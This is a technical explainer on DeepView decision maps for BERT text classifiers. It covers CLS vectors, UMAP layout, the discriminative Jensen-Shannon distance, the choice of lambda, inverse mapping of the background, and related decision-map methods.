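# Two-dimensional maps of BERT text classifiers, compared with explanations of single predictions

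## What a two-dimensional map of a text classifier is

A text classifier is a program that sorts pieces of writing into a fixed set of categories, such as positive and negative film reviews. Many are built on BERT, a neural network released by Google in 2018 that turns text into lists of numbers. A two-dimensional map of a classifier, or decision map, is a scatter plot with a coloured background. Each dot represents one text, and the background colour at each position shows which category the classifier would predict there. The map lets a person view hundreds of decisions together and see where the predictions change from one category to another.

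DeepView, a method from Bielefeld University, produces maps of this kind. Schulz, Hinder and Hammer (2020) introduced it for image classifiers in *DeepView*, and Roberts, Schulz and colleagues (2024) adapted it to BERT in *Targeted Visualization of the Backbone of Encoder LLMs*.

### From a sentence to a probability

Roberts and colleagues use the negative review "I do not like this movie." as an example. BERT cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each of the six words is common enough to be its own token, and the full stop is a seventh. BERT then adds a marker called CLS (short for "classification") at the front and another marker at the end, so the input is nine tokens long.

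The encoder, by far the largest part of the network, starts with one vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token and passes the nine vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every vector using information from the others, so the vector for "like" differs from the one it would have in "I like this movie." In BERT-base, the smaller of the two original versions, a vector has 768 numbers. The marker at the front has no meaning of its own, so its vector can serve as a summary of the whole sentence. This vector, called the CLS vector, is the only information about the sentence that is passed to the next stage.

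That stage is the classification head, a small network that turns the 768 numbers into one probability per category, such as 0.97 for negative and 0.03 for positive. The classifier predicts the category with the higher probability.

BERT comes with a trained encoder. Its developers had it fill in missing words across a large body of text, so it already captures a good deal about English before anyone trains it on film reviews. There are several ways to build a classifier on top of that, and Roberts and colleagues compare three:

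- Frozen BERT keeps the encoder as it is, and only the head learns. A sentence has the same CLS vector whatever the task. The head has to do all the work, and Roberts and colleagues mostly gave it three layers. (They call this setting "pre-trained".)
- Fine-tuned BERT learns one task with encoder and head together. The CLS vectors themselves shift to suit the task, and a head with a single linear layer, in effect one weighted sum of the 768 numbers for each category, is enough.
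- Multi-task BERT has one encoder that learns several tasks at once, with a separate head for each. Roberts and colleagues used seven datasets from GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks that includes sentiment, grammatical acceptability, paraphrase and inference between sentences, and shuffled the examples together.

The choice greatly affects accuracy. On SST2, the film-review dataset in GLUE, the frozen classifier got 80% right, the fine-tuned one 92% and the multi-task one 91%. On MNLI, where the classifier must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the figures were 47%, 84% and 83%. The choice also affects the map, because the dots are CLS vectors and training the encoder moves them.

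### The decision function, and why nobody can simply draw it

The decision function gives class probabilities for every possible input vector, including a vast number that no sentence would produce. For a BERT classifier with its CLS vectors as input, this function is the classification head. The decision boundary is the set of points where the predicted class changes.

Both ideas are easiest to see in a much simpler classifier, one that describes each review by two numbers, the count *x* of words of praise and the count *y* of words of complaint, and gives the probability of "positive" as 1/(1 + e^−(x − y)). A review with three words of praise and one of complaint gets 0.88, and a review with those counts swapped gets 0.12. Equal counts give exactly 0.5, so the decision boundary is the straight line *x* = *y*. To draw the whole function, one computes the probability at each point of a fine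 grid over the plane and colours the point by the predicted category, paler where the probability is close to 0.5, then plots the actual reviews on top. The drawing leaves nothing out, because each position on it is one possible input. Schulz and colleagues want to recover this textbook picture for deep networks.

The recipe doesn't work with 768 numbers per text, and they give three reasons. One is that the number of positions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Even a grid that allowed only two values for each of the 768 numbers would have about 10^231 points.

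The dots on the map are placed by dimension reduction, which gives high-dimensional points positions on a plane while keeping as much of their structure as possible. Ordinary methods are designed to preserve all of the structure, but a plane can't hold all of it, so they often lose the parts that matter. Schulz and colleagues give the example of a layout of photographs that preserves differences in brightness rather than in what the photographs depict. A similar layout of film reviews might arrange them by length or genre, with positive and negative reviews mixed together.

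Unlimited computing power would not remove the remaining obstacle. The decision function extends over 768 dimensions, and flattening it onto two without any guidance would destroy most of its information. No continuous and reversible mapping exists between a plane and a space of higher dimension, so anyone who draws a map has to choose which part of the function to show.

DeepView uses the classifier to guide how it lays out the data in two dimensions. It uses a discriminative distance, which grows with the change in the classifier's prediction between two points. It then computes predictions only for the part of the space that the resulting plane represents. The map therefore approximates part of the decision function, as Schulz and colleagues state.

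### How UMAP places the dots

The dimension reduction inside DeepView is UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection), which McInnes, Healy and Melville published in 2018. UMAP works on pairs of points. In the original space it gives each pair a link strength between 0 and 1. Measured from point *i*, the strength of its link to point *j* is

exp(−max(d² − ρ, 0)/σ)

where *d* is the distance between the two points, ρ is the squared distance from *i* to its nearest neighbour, and σ is a scale that UMAP sets separately for each point according to how crowded its surroundings are. The nearest neighbour always gets a strength of 1, and the strength then falls off quickly. How quickly depends on how many neighbours the user asks UMAP to consider; Schulz and colleagues set this to 30. The same link measured from *j* can have a different strength, so UMAP merges the two values *p* and *q*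 into *p* + *q* − *pq*. Strengths of 0.5 and 0.2, for example, give 0.6.

Two dots at distance *r* on the plane have a link strength of 1/(1 + a·r^(2b)), where *a* and *b* are adjustable constants. UMAP moves the dots until these strengths match the original ones as closely as possible. It measures the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much probabilities differ. This process pulls strongly linked dots together and pushes weakly linked dots apart when they are too close.

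The axes have no meaning because only the distances between dots enter this calculation. Rotating or flipping the finished layout does not change how well it fits the data, so a dot further to the right is not "more positive" than its neighbours. The fit also barely constrains the exact size of large gaps, because the link strengths between distant groups are near zero whether the gap is wide or very wide. Because σ adapts to local crowding, a cluster that looks tight on the plane may be loose in the original space.

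### Why a plot of embeddings is not a decision map

Plots made with UMAP, or with t-SNE, an older method of the same family, are common in research on language models. In *Explainable Mapper*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) call dimension reduction with visualisation a common approach to exploring embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to words or texts. In a typical example, *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) takes BERT's CLS vectors for sentences that each use one of four grammatical constructions, such as the ditransitive ("she gave him a book"), plots them in two dimensions with t-SNE and a second method, and colours each dot by its construction.

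In a t-SNE plot coloured by label, the positions come from distances between vectors and the colours come from the labels of the sentences, so no classifier is involved. Separate clusters of colour are decent evidence that some classifier could tell the categories apart. But the plot doesn't show where any particular classifier draws its boundary, and the blank space between clusters doesn't represent a prediction. If two people each trained a head on the same frozen CLS vectors, and the two heads disagreed on a tenth of the texts, the plot would be identical for both.

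Schulz and colleagues use a toy example to show what the background adds. Their classifier separates purple points from orange ones, but one stray orange point lies among the purple ones. A plain scatter plot would show only the point itself, while the DeepView map also shows a small orange area around it. This area reveals that the classifier has overfitted: it learned an exception for a single training point and would now predict "orange" for anything nearby.

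DeepView gets to such a picture in four steps:

1. It places the data points on the plane with UMAP, using the discriminative distance.
2. It lays a fine regular grid over the plane and assigns a high-dimensional vector to each grid point by means of an inverse map, a function that leads from the plane back to the original space.
3. It runs the classifier on these vectors and records the predicted category and the certainty of each prediction.
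4. It colours the background at each grid point accordingly, so that category and certainty are both visible behind the dots.

### Local and global explanation

Most methods for explaining a classifier are local, meaning that they deal with one input at a time. A local explanation of the review above might score each word's contribution to the prediction "negative", with "not" presumably near the top. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour more broadly. Roberts and colleagues count methods based on dimension reduction as global, along with techniques such as probing, which tests what information a model's vectors contain. But a decision map is global only in a limited sense, because it covers only the texts that someone chose to put on it (250 per map when Roberts and colleagues compared distances) and the part of the decision function that the plane represents. Schulz and colleagues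 present DeepView as a complement to explanations of single decisions and expect the combination to be more useful than either alone.

### Where the method comes from

The distance measure is the oldest part of such a map. Kaski, Sinkkonen and Peltonen (2001), in *Bankruptcy analysis with self-organizing maps in learning metrics*, mapped companies to show their risk of failure. They estimated the probability of bankruptcy within the next few years from each company's data, and treated a small change in the data as a long distance if it changed that estimate a lot. They computed the map with a self-organizing map, a technique older than UMAP, and the result emphasised the directions in which the probability of bankruptcy changed the most. They wanted a better picture of the companies and were not inspecting a classifier.

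*How to visualize a classifier?* (Schulz, Gisbrecht and colleagues, 2012) proposed a way to draw any classifier that outputs a smooth value for the distance to the nearest class boundary as well as a predicted class. In *Using Discriminative Dimensionality Reduction to Visualize Classifiers* (2015), Schulz, Gisbrecht and Hammer presented a general framework for showing a given classifier and a data set together in two dimensions. This framework had to estimate how densely the data fill the input space, which is infeasible for the inputs of deep networks. In 2020, DeepView avoided this estimate by taking the probabilities directly from the network. Its creators tested it on two standard sets of small images, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST.

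Before the BERT extension, *EBBE-Text* (Delaforge, Azé and colleagues, 2022) presented a tool for neural text classifiers with two categories that displays the decision boundary and each text's distance from it. Roberts and colleagues extended DeepView to BERT, using the CLS vector as the input and cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors, as the ordinary distance. They applied it across all three training regimes.

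Their preprint dates from 2024, when Roberts presented the work at a workshop of the ECML PKDD machine-learning conference. In the workshop slides, dated September 2024, Roberts advertised learning to tune DeepView, discovering hidden bias in data, and detecting adversarial inputs, which are texts altered to fool the classifier. The preprint has experiments on tuning and adversarial inputs but none on bias, so on the preprint's evidence, discovering bias is still only a proposal. The published version, by Roberts, Schulz and colleagues (2026), keeps the title and adds Sarah Schröder as an author. It appeared in workshop proceedings that Bielefeld University lists as revised selected papers.

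Researchers have since applied DeepView to other kinds of data. In *A Possible Human-Centered Embedding Space Search in Degenerate Clifford Algebras*, Roberts, Kamdem Teyou and colleagues (2026) used it to compare embeddings of knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts about linked entities. They used only Euclidean distance and left out the discriminative distance. One reason, for which they cite the work on BERT, was that their model had already learned from labelled examples.

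## Placing the texts: which vectors and which distance

Drawing a map with UMAP requires choosing what the dots represent, how many to draw and how to measure the distance between the items they represent. The choice of distance has the largest effect on the finished map, and most of the mathematics in DeepView is used to define it.

### Why the map starts from CLS vectors

DeepView needs a distance between inputs and a way to interpolate, that is, to compute points between two inputs. Photographs meet this requirement. Averaging two of them pixel by pixel gives something like a double exposure, which a classifier still accepts as an image. Sentences don't meet it, because a computer stores each token as its position in the vocabulary list, and the average of the positions of "good" and "awful" would point to some unrelated word. There is also no obvious midpoint between a sentence of six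 words and one of thirty. In 2020 Schulz and colleagues named text analysis as an interesting next application but left open how to extend their distance to data that unfold over time.

Roberts and colleagues avoid the problem by starting the map after the encoder, with CLS vectors as inputs. The point halfway between two CLS vectors is also a list of 768 numbers, so the classification head can turn it into probabilities even if no sentence has exactly that vector, which is quite possible.

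The drawback is that the map doesn't show how the encoder produced the vectors. If the encoder gives two very different sentences nearly the same CLS vector, their dots will be neighbours, and the map won't show which words made the vectors similar.

Roberts and colleagues chose cosine distance as the ordinary distance between CLS vectors. It is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. They call it the most natural choice in this setting and don't report a comparison with Euclidean (straight-line) distance. In the documentation of the DeepView software, Schulz and colleagues write that they usually use cosine distance for language and Euclidean distance for images.

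The convention is reasonable, but cosine distance ignores the length of a vector, which can affect the classifier's score. A linear head computes a weighted sum, so doubling a vector's length doubles its score, ignoring the constant term. Doubling a score from 1 to 2 raises the probability from 0.73 to 0.88, yet the cosine distance between the two vectors is zero. BERT's last layer normalises its output, which keeps the lengths fairly similar, so ignoring length probably makes little difference in practice.

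### How many texts, and what they cost

To compare distances, Roberts and colleagues sampled 250 random texts per dataset, none of which the classifier had trained on. To look for an attacked text, they mapped 5,000 texts from the combined training and validation parts of the film-review dataset SST2. SST2 has only 872 validation sentences, so the model had already trained on more than four fifths of the mapped texts. Classifiers tend to be more certain about texts they have trained on, so a map made mostly of them can look tidier than the model's behaviour on new reviews would justify.

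Sample size also determines which groups are visible. A kind of text that makes up 1% of the data appears as about 50 dots on a map of 5,000 texts, but as only two or three on a map of 250, too few to recognise as a group.

DeepView is hard to apply to larger samples because it needs a distance for every pair of texts, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of texts. There are 31,125 pairs among 250 texts and about 12.5 million among 5,000. Each pair also needs several runs of the classifier, because the discriminative distance depends on predictions at points between the two texts. By default, the software divides the line between two texts into five steps, which gives four intermediate points per pair, or roughly 50 million extra predictions for a map of 5,000 texts.

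Schulz and colleagues report that this calculation took about 90 seconds for 600 images on a standard desktop computer with a consumer graphics card, and that it was the slowest part of the procedure. If the time grows with the square of the sample size, 5,000 images would take about an hour and three quarters. A BERT map should need less computation per pair, because the encoder runs once for each text and only the small head has to process the intermediate points. Colouring the background adds little by comparison, because the default grid of 100 by 100 positions requires 10,000 predictions however many texts there are.

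Roberts and colleagues avoided most of this computation for the 5,000-text map because they used only ordinary distance, and the software has an option to skip the discriminative calculation in that case. For maps that need the calculation, Schulz and colleagues note that approximations like those in UMAP could in principle reduce the work, but they computed all pairs directly.

### Measuring the difference between two predictions

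To compare two points by their predictions, DeepView has to compare two probability distributions, and it does so with the Jensen-Shannon metric. For distributions *P* and *Q*, let *M* be their average, (*P* + *Q*)/2. The metric is

d_JS(*P*, *Q*) = √( [D(*P*‖*M*) + D(*Q*‖*M*)] / 2 )

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. D(*P*‖*M*) is the sum, over all categories, of the probability under *P* times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities under *P* and *M*. Comparing *P* and *Q* with their average keeps the result finite even if one of them gives some category a probability of zero. The square root is there so that the measure behaves like a proper distance, in which going from one distribution to another by way of a third is never a shortcut.

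With natural logarithms, two reviews with probabilities of being positive of 0.9 and 0.1 are 0.607 apart. The largest possible distance, between two completely certain and opposite predictions, is √(ln 2), or about 0.833.

Equal changes in probability can produce different distances under this metric. A change from 0.50 to 0.55 gives a distance of 0.035, while a change from 0.95 to 1.00 gives 0.133, almost four times as much. In a layout that relies heavily on predictions, small differences in confidence among texts the classifier is already sure about can therefore take up a lot of space.

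### Why the two endpoints are not enough

The simplest discriminative distance would be the Jensen-Shannon metric between the predictions for two texts. Schulz and colleagues reject it for two reasons. First, all texts with identical predictions would have a distance of zero and so land on the same point, even if they differed in other ways. Second, when two texts have the same predicted category, their predictions alone aren't enough to tell whether they belong to the same region of the input space or to two regions with a different category in between.

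To see the second problem, take two positive reviews and follow the straight line from one CLS vector to the other in five steps. Suppose the head gives these probabilities of "positive" at the six points:

0.95, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.95

The line passes through a region where the classifier would firmly predict "negative". The endpoint distance is 0, because both ends have a probability of 0.95. But the five steps have Jensen-Shannon distances of 0.312, 0.385, 0, 0.385 and 0.312, which add up to about 1.39. The two reviews are therefore much further apart along the path than any two predictions could be when compared directly.

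DeepView uses such a sum along the path. The exact distance is the length of the shortest continuous path between the two points, where a path's length is the limit of these sums as the steps become finer. Searching all paths through 768 dimensions is infeasible, so DeepView sums over a few equal steps along the straight line. Schulz and colleagues adopt this shortcut from earlier work on learned metrics, which had found it a good compromise between speed and accuracy for dimension reduction.

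The shortcut can make the distance too long or too short. If a region of positive predictions is curved like a horseshoe, the straight line between its two tips crosses negative territory, although a route through the bend would not. The straight-line distance is then too long, and two reviews from one connected region can look as if they came from separate ones. A large gap on the map is therefore weaker evidence of two separate regions than the exact definition would suggest. The distance can be too short when a strip of negative predictions is narrower than a fifth of the line, because the strip can fall between two neighbouring points of a five-step path and be left out of the sum.

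### Adding ordinary distance back in

Summing along a path doesn't prevent texts from collapsing onto each other, because a line on which the prediction never changes still has length zero. Schulz and colleagues add a share of ordinary distance for this purpose. The full formula is

d(*x*, *y*) ≈ Σ [ (1 − λ) · d_JS(f(pᵢ₋₁), f(pᵢ)) + λ · d_S(pᵢ₋₁, pᵢ) ]

Here f is the classifier, d_S is the ordinary distance, and the sum runs over the *n* steps from *i* = 1 to *n*. The point pᵢ lies a fraction *i*/*n* of the way from *x* to *y*. The user sets λ, a number between 0 and 1, to control how much each kind of distance contributes.

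The following invented numbers show what lambda does when one positive review, with a probability of 0.95, is compared to three others. The ordinary distance to each is 0.30, so only the predictions along the line differ.

| Other review | Probability of "positive" along the line | Distance at λ = 0 | at λ = 0.8 | at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, same region | 0.95 throughout | 0 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
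| Negative | 0.95, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Positive, beyond a negative region | 0.95, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.95 | 1.39 | 0.52 | 0.30 |

At λ = 1 the three reviews are equally far away. At λ = 0 the positive review from the same region coincides with the starting point, even though their CLS vectors differ. The intermediate value keeps some of that difference and still brings reviews with similar predictions closer. It also puts the positive review that lies beyond the negative region further away than the negative review, which an endpoint comparison can't do.

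How much each part contributes to the result depends on both lambda and the units of the ordinary distance, so lambda is not a percentage share. Euclidean distances between images have a very different scale from cosine distances between CLS vectors, so a lambda that works for images can't simply be carried over to text.

Cosine distance brings a further complication that neither paper discusses. Unlike Euclidean distances, the cosine distances between successive points on a straight line don't add up to the distance between its ends. For two vectors of equal length at an angle of 60 degrees, the cosine distance is 0.5, but the cosine distances of five steps along the line between them add up to only 0.11, and the total shrinks towards zero as the steps become finer. If a program follows the formula literally, adding steps therefore reduces the influence of ordinary distance. A program can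 avoid this by computing the cosine distance once, between the two texts, and adding it to the sum of the Jensen-Shannon steps. Anyone who reports a value of lambda for text should say which method the program uses and how many steps it takes.

### The link to the Fisher metric

The discriminative part of the distance is a new way to compute distances based on the Fisher metric, a standard tool for measuring how quickly a probability distribution changes. The bankruptcy maps of 2001 were already based on this metric. Schulz and colleagues prove that for a smooth classifier and λ = 0, the Fisher distance between any two points is √8 times the distance given by their exact definition.

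A small change in a two-category prediction makes it clear where the factor comes from. If the probability moves from *p* to *p* + δ, with δ very small, the Jensen-Shannon metric gives approximately

δ / √( 8 · *p* · (1 − *p*) )

and the Fisher metric gives δ / √( *p* · (1 − *p*) ). The ratio is √8, about 2.83, at every step, so it is also the ratio for a whole path. The factor has no effect on a layout at λ = 0, since UMAP adjusts its scale to the data. At values between 0 and 1 it would alter the balance with ordinary distance.

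The older calculation needs gradients, which describe how each probability responds to a small change in each of the input's numbers. DeepView's reformulation needs only predictions, so it also works for classifiers whose output jumps from one value to another and has no useful gradient. Roberts and colleagues use DeepView this way in one of their maps, where the classifier is a simple vote among the five nearest CLS vectors. The software requires little of the user beyond a function that accepts a batch of inputs and returns valid probabilities for each.

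### A linear head leaves nothing but the probability

For the simplest BERT classifiers, the discriminative distance reduces to a formula with only two numbers. Neither Schulz and colleagues nor Roberts and colleagues mention this, but it follows from their definitions in a few lines.

Suppose there are two categories and the head is purely linear. The head computes a score for each category as a weighted sum of the 768 numbers plus a constant. The probability of "positive" depends only on the positive score minus the negative score, and rises with that difference. Along a straight line between two CLS vectors, the difference changes at a constant rate, so the probability rises all the way, falls all the way or stays the same, and can't dip and recover as it does in the example above.

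With ever finer steps, each step contributes the small-change expression from the Fisher comparison. Adding up all steps from a probability *p* at one end to a probability *q* at the other gives

| arcsin √*p* − arcsin √*q* | / √2

For 0.9 and 0.1 this is 0.656, and five equal steps give a close sum of about 0.652. No other route is shorter than the straight line here, since any route must take the probability from 0.9 to 0.1.

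At λ = 0, the two CLS vectors drop out of the formula, and the distance between two texts depends only on their predicted probabilities. Two reviews with a probability of 0.9 have a distance of zero even if one is a sarcastic remark about a musical and the other a long, misclassified complaint about a war film. All the texts can therefore be placed on a line segment no longer than 1.11. UMAP may bend this segment or scatter the dots around it to fill the plane, but the second dimension of the map contains no information about the texts. A histogram of the predicted probabilities would show as much and be easier to read.

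The result applies only to some classifiers. It seems to apply fully to the fine-tuned classifiers, which have a single linear layer, on the six GLUE datasets with two categories. The seventh dataset, MNLI, has three categories, and the probability of one of them can rise and then fall along a line even with a linear head. The same can happen with the three-layer heads of most frozen classifiers, if they have the usual nonlinear functions between the layers.

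Whether the formula holds exactly for BERT depends on where the CLS vector is taken. In the usual implementations, the vector passes through a pooling layer between the encoder and the linear layer. The pooling layer forms 768 new weighted sums and maps each into the range between −1 and 1 with the tanh function. If the map starts from the vectors after this layer, the remaining head is linear and the formula holds exactly. If it starts from the vectors before it, the pooling layer is part of the classifier that DeepView examines. The difference in scores then no longer changes at a constant rate along a line, and the probability may switch between rising and falling. Roberts and colleagues don't specify on which side of the pooling layer they take the CLS vector, so it is unclear whether the formula holds exactly for their maps.

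Users write the function that connects DeepView to the model, so they can answer this question for their own maps by checking whether that function includes the pooling layer.

### Choosing lambda

Schulz and colleagues choose the largest lambda that doesn't noticeably worsen neighbour agreement, which is high when dots that lie close together tend to have the same predicted category. For both their image datasets, they tried values between 0.2 and 0.8 and chose 0.65, which is also the software's default. Roberts and colleagues tested values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 and chose 0.8 for frozen BERT and 1 for fine-tuned BERT, including the multi-task model.

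Choosing the largest acceptable lambda preserves as much of the variation within each category as the separation of categories allows. A smaller value would separate the categories more clearly and improve neighbour agreement, but almost by construction. The distance would then consist mainly of differences between predictions, so texts with the same prediction would end up close together. The software's documentation recommends a smaller lambda when a map has no visible clusters of categories, but warns that too small a value can make clusters collapse until they no longer represent any structure in the data. Roberts and colleagues found that most of the variation within each category disappeared when they set lambda to 0 with frozen BERT on SST2.

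The rule still leaves much to judgement because it sets no numerical threshold for a noticeable loss. Roberts and colleagues searched in steps of 0.2, so they never tested a value such as 0.9 for frozen BERT. They also used one setting for each type of model, although the best value could differ between a sentiment task and a grammar task. When mapping a new classifier, it makes sense to treat 0.8 as a starting point and repeat the search on the new data.

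At λ = 1 the discriminative term has a weight of zero, so the layout uses no predictions. It is an ordinary UMAP plot of CLS vectors with cosine distance, and the classifier affects only the background colours.

With fine-tuned BERT, the category labels influence the layout even at λ = 1, because training on them changed the encoder and with it the CLS vectors. Maps at λ = 1 are still more informative for some purposes. If positive and negative reviews form separate clusters there, the encoder has separated them. At λ = 0.8, the same clusters might come from the encoder, the discriminative distance or both, and a single map doesn't show which. Readers should therefore know the value of λ before drawing conclusions from a map's clusters.

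### From distances to positions

UMAP converts the finished distances into link strengths, as in any other use of the method. In the example of the four reviews at λ = 0.8, the positive review that served as the starting point has distances of 0.24, 0.40 and 0.52 to the others. Its link to the nearest, the positive review from the same region, has a strength of 1. If UMAP's scale σ for this point is 0.1, the link to the negative review has a strength of about 0.37, and the link to the positive review beyond the negative region about 0.12. At λ = 1, where all three distances are 0.30, all three links would have a strength of 1, and UMAP would have no basis for placing one review closer than another.

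For a pair with strength *v* in the original space and *w* on the plane, the mismatch is

*v* · ln(*v*/*w*) + (1 − *v*) · ln((1 − *v*)/(1 − *w*))

and UMAP tries to make the sum over all pairs as small as possible. In the simplest case, where the constants *a* and *b* are both 1, two dots at a distance of 1 have a link strength of 0.5. If the starting review and the one beyond the negative region were that close, with an original strength of 0.12, their pair would add about 0.33 to the total. Moving them to a distance of about 2.7 would bring their strength on the plane down to 0.12 and their mismatch to zero. The negative review would fit best at a distance of about 1.3.

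These preferred distances usually conflict, because each dot belongs to hundreds of pairs but has only two coordinates. The final layout is a compromise, and adding texts to the sample can move the existing dots.

Three of UMAP's settings visibly affect the map. One is the number of neighbours, 30 by default. Small values bring out fine local groupings and can break the map into many islands, while large values give more weight to the overall arrangement. Whether a value is small depends on the sample size, since 30 neighbours are 12% of a map of 250 texts but only 0.6% of a map of 5,000. If a group has fewer than 30 members, some of their neighbours must come from outside it, which pulls the group towards the rest of the data and can make a handful of unusual texts harder to spot.

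The minimum distance controls how tightly dots can pack together. At low values, clusters become dense clumps in which individual texts are hard to pick out. The software's default is 0.1, but Schulz and colleagues used 1 for their map of clothing images. The spread, 1.0 by default, sets the overall scale of the layout, and UMAP derives *a* and *b* from the spread and the minimum distance. Since both settings change how compact the clusters look, compactness alone is weak evidence about the classifier.

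UMAP also uses random numbers, which the program generates from a starting number called the random seed. Two runs on identical distances can produce different pictures unless the user fixes the seed. Anyone comparing maps at several values of lambda should keep the seed, the sample and the other settings the same, because changing any of them could also move the dots.

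## Colouring the background and what part of the classifier it shows

UMAP produces a map of dots on a blank plane. To colour the background, DeepView needs a vector of 768 numbers for every position, including those where there is no text, because the classification head takes only such vectors as input. UMAP's layout has no exact inverse, so Schulz and colleagues build an approximate one by reversing UMAP's matching procedure.

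### From a position back to a vector

Suppose someone wants to add a new text to a finished map. The encoder supplies its CLS vector, which determines its link strengths to the texts already there, and UMAP looks for the position on the plane whose link strengths match these best. The inverse map swaps the known and the unknown. It starts from a position *y*, computes the link strength *w*ᵢ between that position and the dot of each text *i*, and looks for the vector *x* whose link strengths *v*ᵢ in the original space match best. The mismatch for text *i* is the formula from the layout with the two roles exchanged:

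*w*ᵢ · ln(*w*ᵢ/*v*ᵢ) + (1 − *w*ᵢ) · ln((1 − *w*ᵢ)/(1 − *v*ᵢ))

Here *v*ᵢ is exp(−d²/σᵢ), where d is the ordinary distance between *x* and θᵢ, an adjustable anchor vector that represents text *i*. This stage does not use the discriminative distance, so the classifier affects the inverse map only through the positions of the dots.

Searching 768 dimensions separately for each of 10,000 grid positions would be slow, so Schulz and colleagues simplify the mismatch. Only two parts of it depend on *x*. The part *w*ᵢ · d²/σᵢ pulls *x* towards anchors whose dots are close to *y*, and the part −(1 − *w*ᵢ) · ln(1 − *v*ᵢ) pushes *x* away from anchors whose dots are far from *y*. Schulz and colleagues leave out the push, because in a space with many dimensions most vectors are so far apart that *v*ᵢ, and therefore the push, is almost zero. They prove that if the data contain enough Gaussian noise, the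 average error from leaving it out shrinks at least as fast as e^(−D/2), where D is the number of dimensions. For 768 dimensions this factor is about 10^−167. CLS vectors may well vary in far fewer directions, but even 40 would give a factor of about two in a billion.

Without the push, the best vector is a weighted average of the anchors:

*x*(*y*) = Σ sᵢ(*y*) · θᵢ, with sᵢ(*y*) = (*w*ᵢ(*y*)/σᵢ) / Σⱼ (*w*ⱼ(*y*)/σⱼ)

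The weights sᵢ are positive and add up to 1. A function of this kind, which mixes fixed vectors according to the distance from a set of centres, is a radial basis function network.

The anchors are chosen so that the weighted average at each text's dot equals that text's CLS vector. Using the CLS vectors themselves as anchors would blur the result, because the other texts have some weight even at a text's own dot. In a map with two texts whose dots are a distance of 1 apart, and with *a*, *b* and both scales σ equal to 1, each text has a weight of 2/3 at its own dot and 1/3 at the other. If the first of the 768 numbers in the CLS vector is 0 for text A and 3 for text B, plain averaging would return 1 at A's dot and 2 at B's. Anchors of −3 and 6 correct this, since 2/3 · (−3) + 1/3 · 6 = 0 and 1/3 · (−3) + 2/3 · 6 = 3. For a map of 250 texts, finding the anchors means solving 250 equations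 for each of the 768 numbers. The weights are the same for all 768, so a program has to invert only one matrix.

In the small example, the formula returns 1.5 halfway between the dots and about 3.4 one unit beyond B's dot, which is more than either text has. Much further out, the two weights become equal and the value returns to 1.5 in every direction. Similarly, in the far margins of a real map, the inverse map returns nearly the same vector everywhere, so the colour there shows very little about the classifier.

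The constant *a* controls how local the averaging is. Schulz and colleagues set *b* to 1 for the inverse map and chose the smallest *a* for which the background still matched the predictions at the dots. With *b* at 1, a dot's link strength drops to one half at a distance of 1/√*a*. For the same classifier and dots, a larger *a* therefore makes the background patchier, and a smaller *a* makes the boundaries smoother.

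### Colour, paleness and circles

The colour at each grid position shows the category that the head predicts, and it is paler where the entropy of the predicted probabilities, −Σ *p* · ln *p*, is higher. Entropy is zero for a completely certain prediction and highest when all categories are equally likely. With two categories, a probability of 0.99 gives 8% of the maximum entropy, 0.9 gives 47% and 0.75 gives 81%, so a rather pale area can still contain predictions with three-to-one odds. With the three categories of MNLI, an even split between two of them reaches only 63% of the maximum, so a boundary between two categories looks less pale than a spot where all three meet.

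On the maps of Roberts and colleagues, the colour of a dot shows the text's true label, and a larger circle around a dot means that the background doesn't match the classifier's actual prediction for that text. If a dot differs from its background and has no circle, the classifier got that text wrong. In a map with two categories, a circled dot that differs from its background is a correctly classified text, and a circled dot that matches its background is an error that the colours alone would hide.

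Such disagreements are hard to avoid completely, because two texts with different CLS vectors can have almost the same position on the map, and the inverse map returns only one vector for each position.

### A grid point without a text

For a map of photographs, the inverse map returns an image that a person can look at. Schulz and colleagues mapped 300 CIFAR-10 test images, along with a picture altered to fool the network, and displayed the images corresponding to several positions around that picture. Four of these looked much alike, all natural pictures of ships, but the network's prediction changed from "ship" to "car" and back again, so a viewer could see that the network was wrong in this small region. At another position, the image looked like a bird and the network predicted "ship".

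On a map of clothing images, Schulz and colleagues examined a place where trousers and bags were unexpectedly close together. The generated images showed bags with a small pattern in the top right corner, and the network classified these bags as trousers. They had planted the pattern in the training data as a backdoor, and the generated images revealed it.

Neither check is possible on a BERT map. Each grid point is a CLS vector with no known text, and BERT's encoder can't turn a vector back into words. The head still returns a probability for the vector, but a person can't judge whether the prediction is right without a sentence to read. The best substitute is to read the real texts whose CLS vectors are closest to the grid vector.

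There may also be no text with such a vector. BERT's last layer keeps the lengths of its output vectors fairly similar, but averaging makes vectors shorter. The midpoint between two vectors of equal length at an angle of 60 degrees is 13% shorter than either. Many grid vectors may therefore lie in a region where the encoder never produces vectors. Sample size also limits the grid vectors, because with 250 texts the formula can only return combinations of 250 CLS vectors, which together span at most 249 of the 768 dimensions.

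The background therefore tests only the head, by showing how it responds to mixtures of CLS vectors. It doesn't show how the prediction would change if someone changed a word in a review, because the changed review would pass through the encoder first and could end up anywhere in the space, even far from the vectors used to make the map.

### The background is a single surface

In *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps* (2024), Wang and Telea studied how much of the input space a decision map covers. They compared DeepView with two other methods. DBM (Decision Boundary Maps) trains a neural network as its inverse map, and SDBM (Supervised Decision Boundary Maps) trains a network to produce the layout and the inverse map together.

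Their first experiment used data with only three dimensions, so they could draw the true decision boundary and compare it with the maps. They used three measurements of each of 100 iris flowers, from two species that no flat boundary separates perfectly. They trained six common classifiers: logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest, a neural network, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier. They recorded each classifier's prediction on a grid of 150 × 150 × 150 points, which gave them the true regions and the boundary between them. They then drew, in the same space, the points that each inverse map assigns to its decision map.

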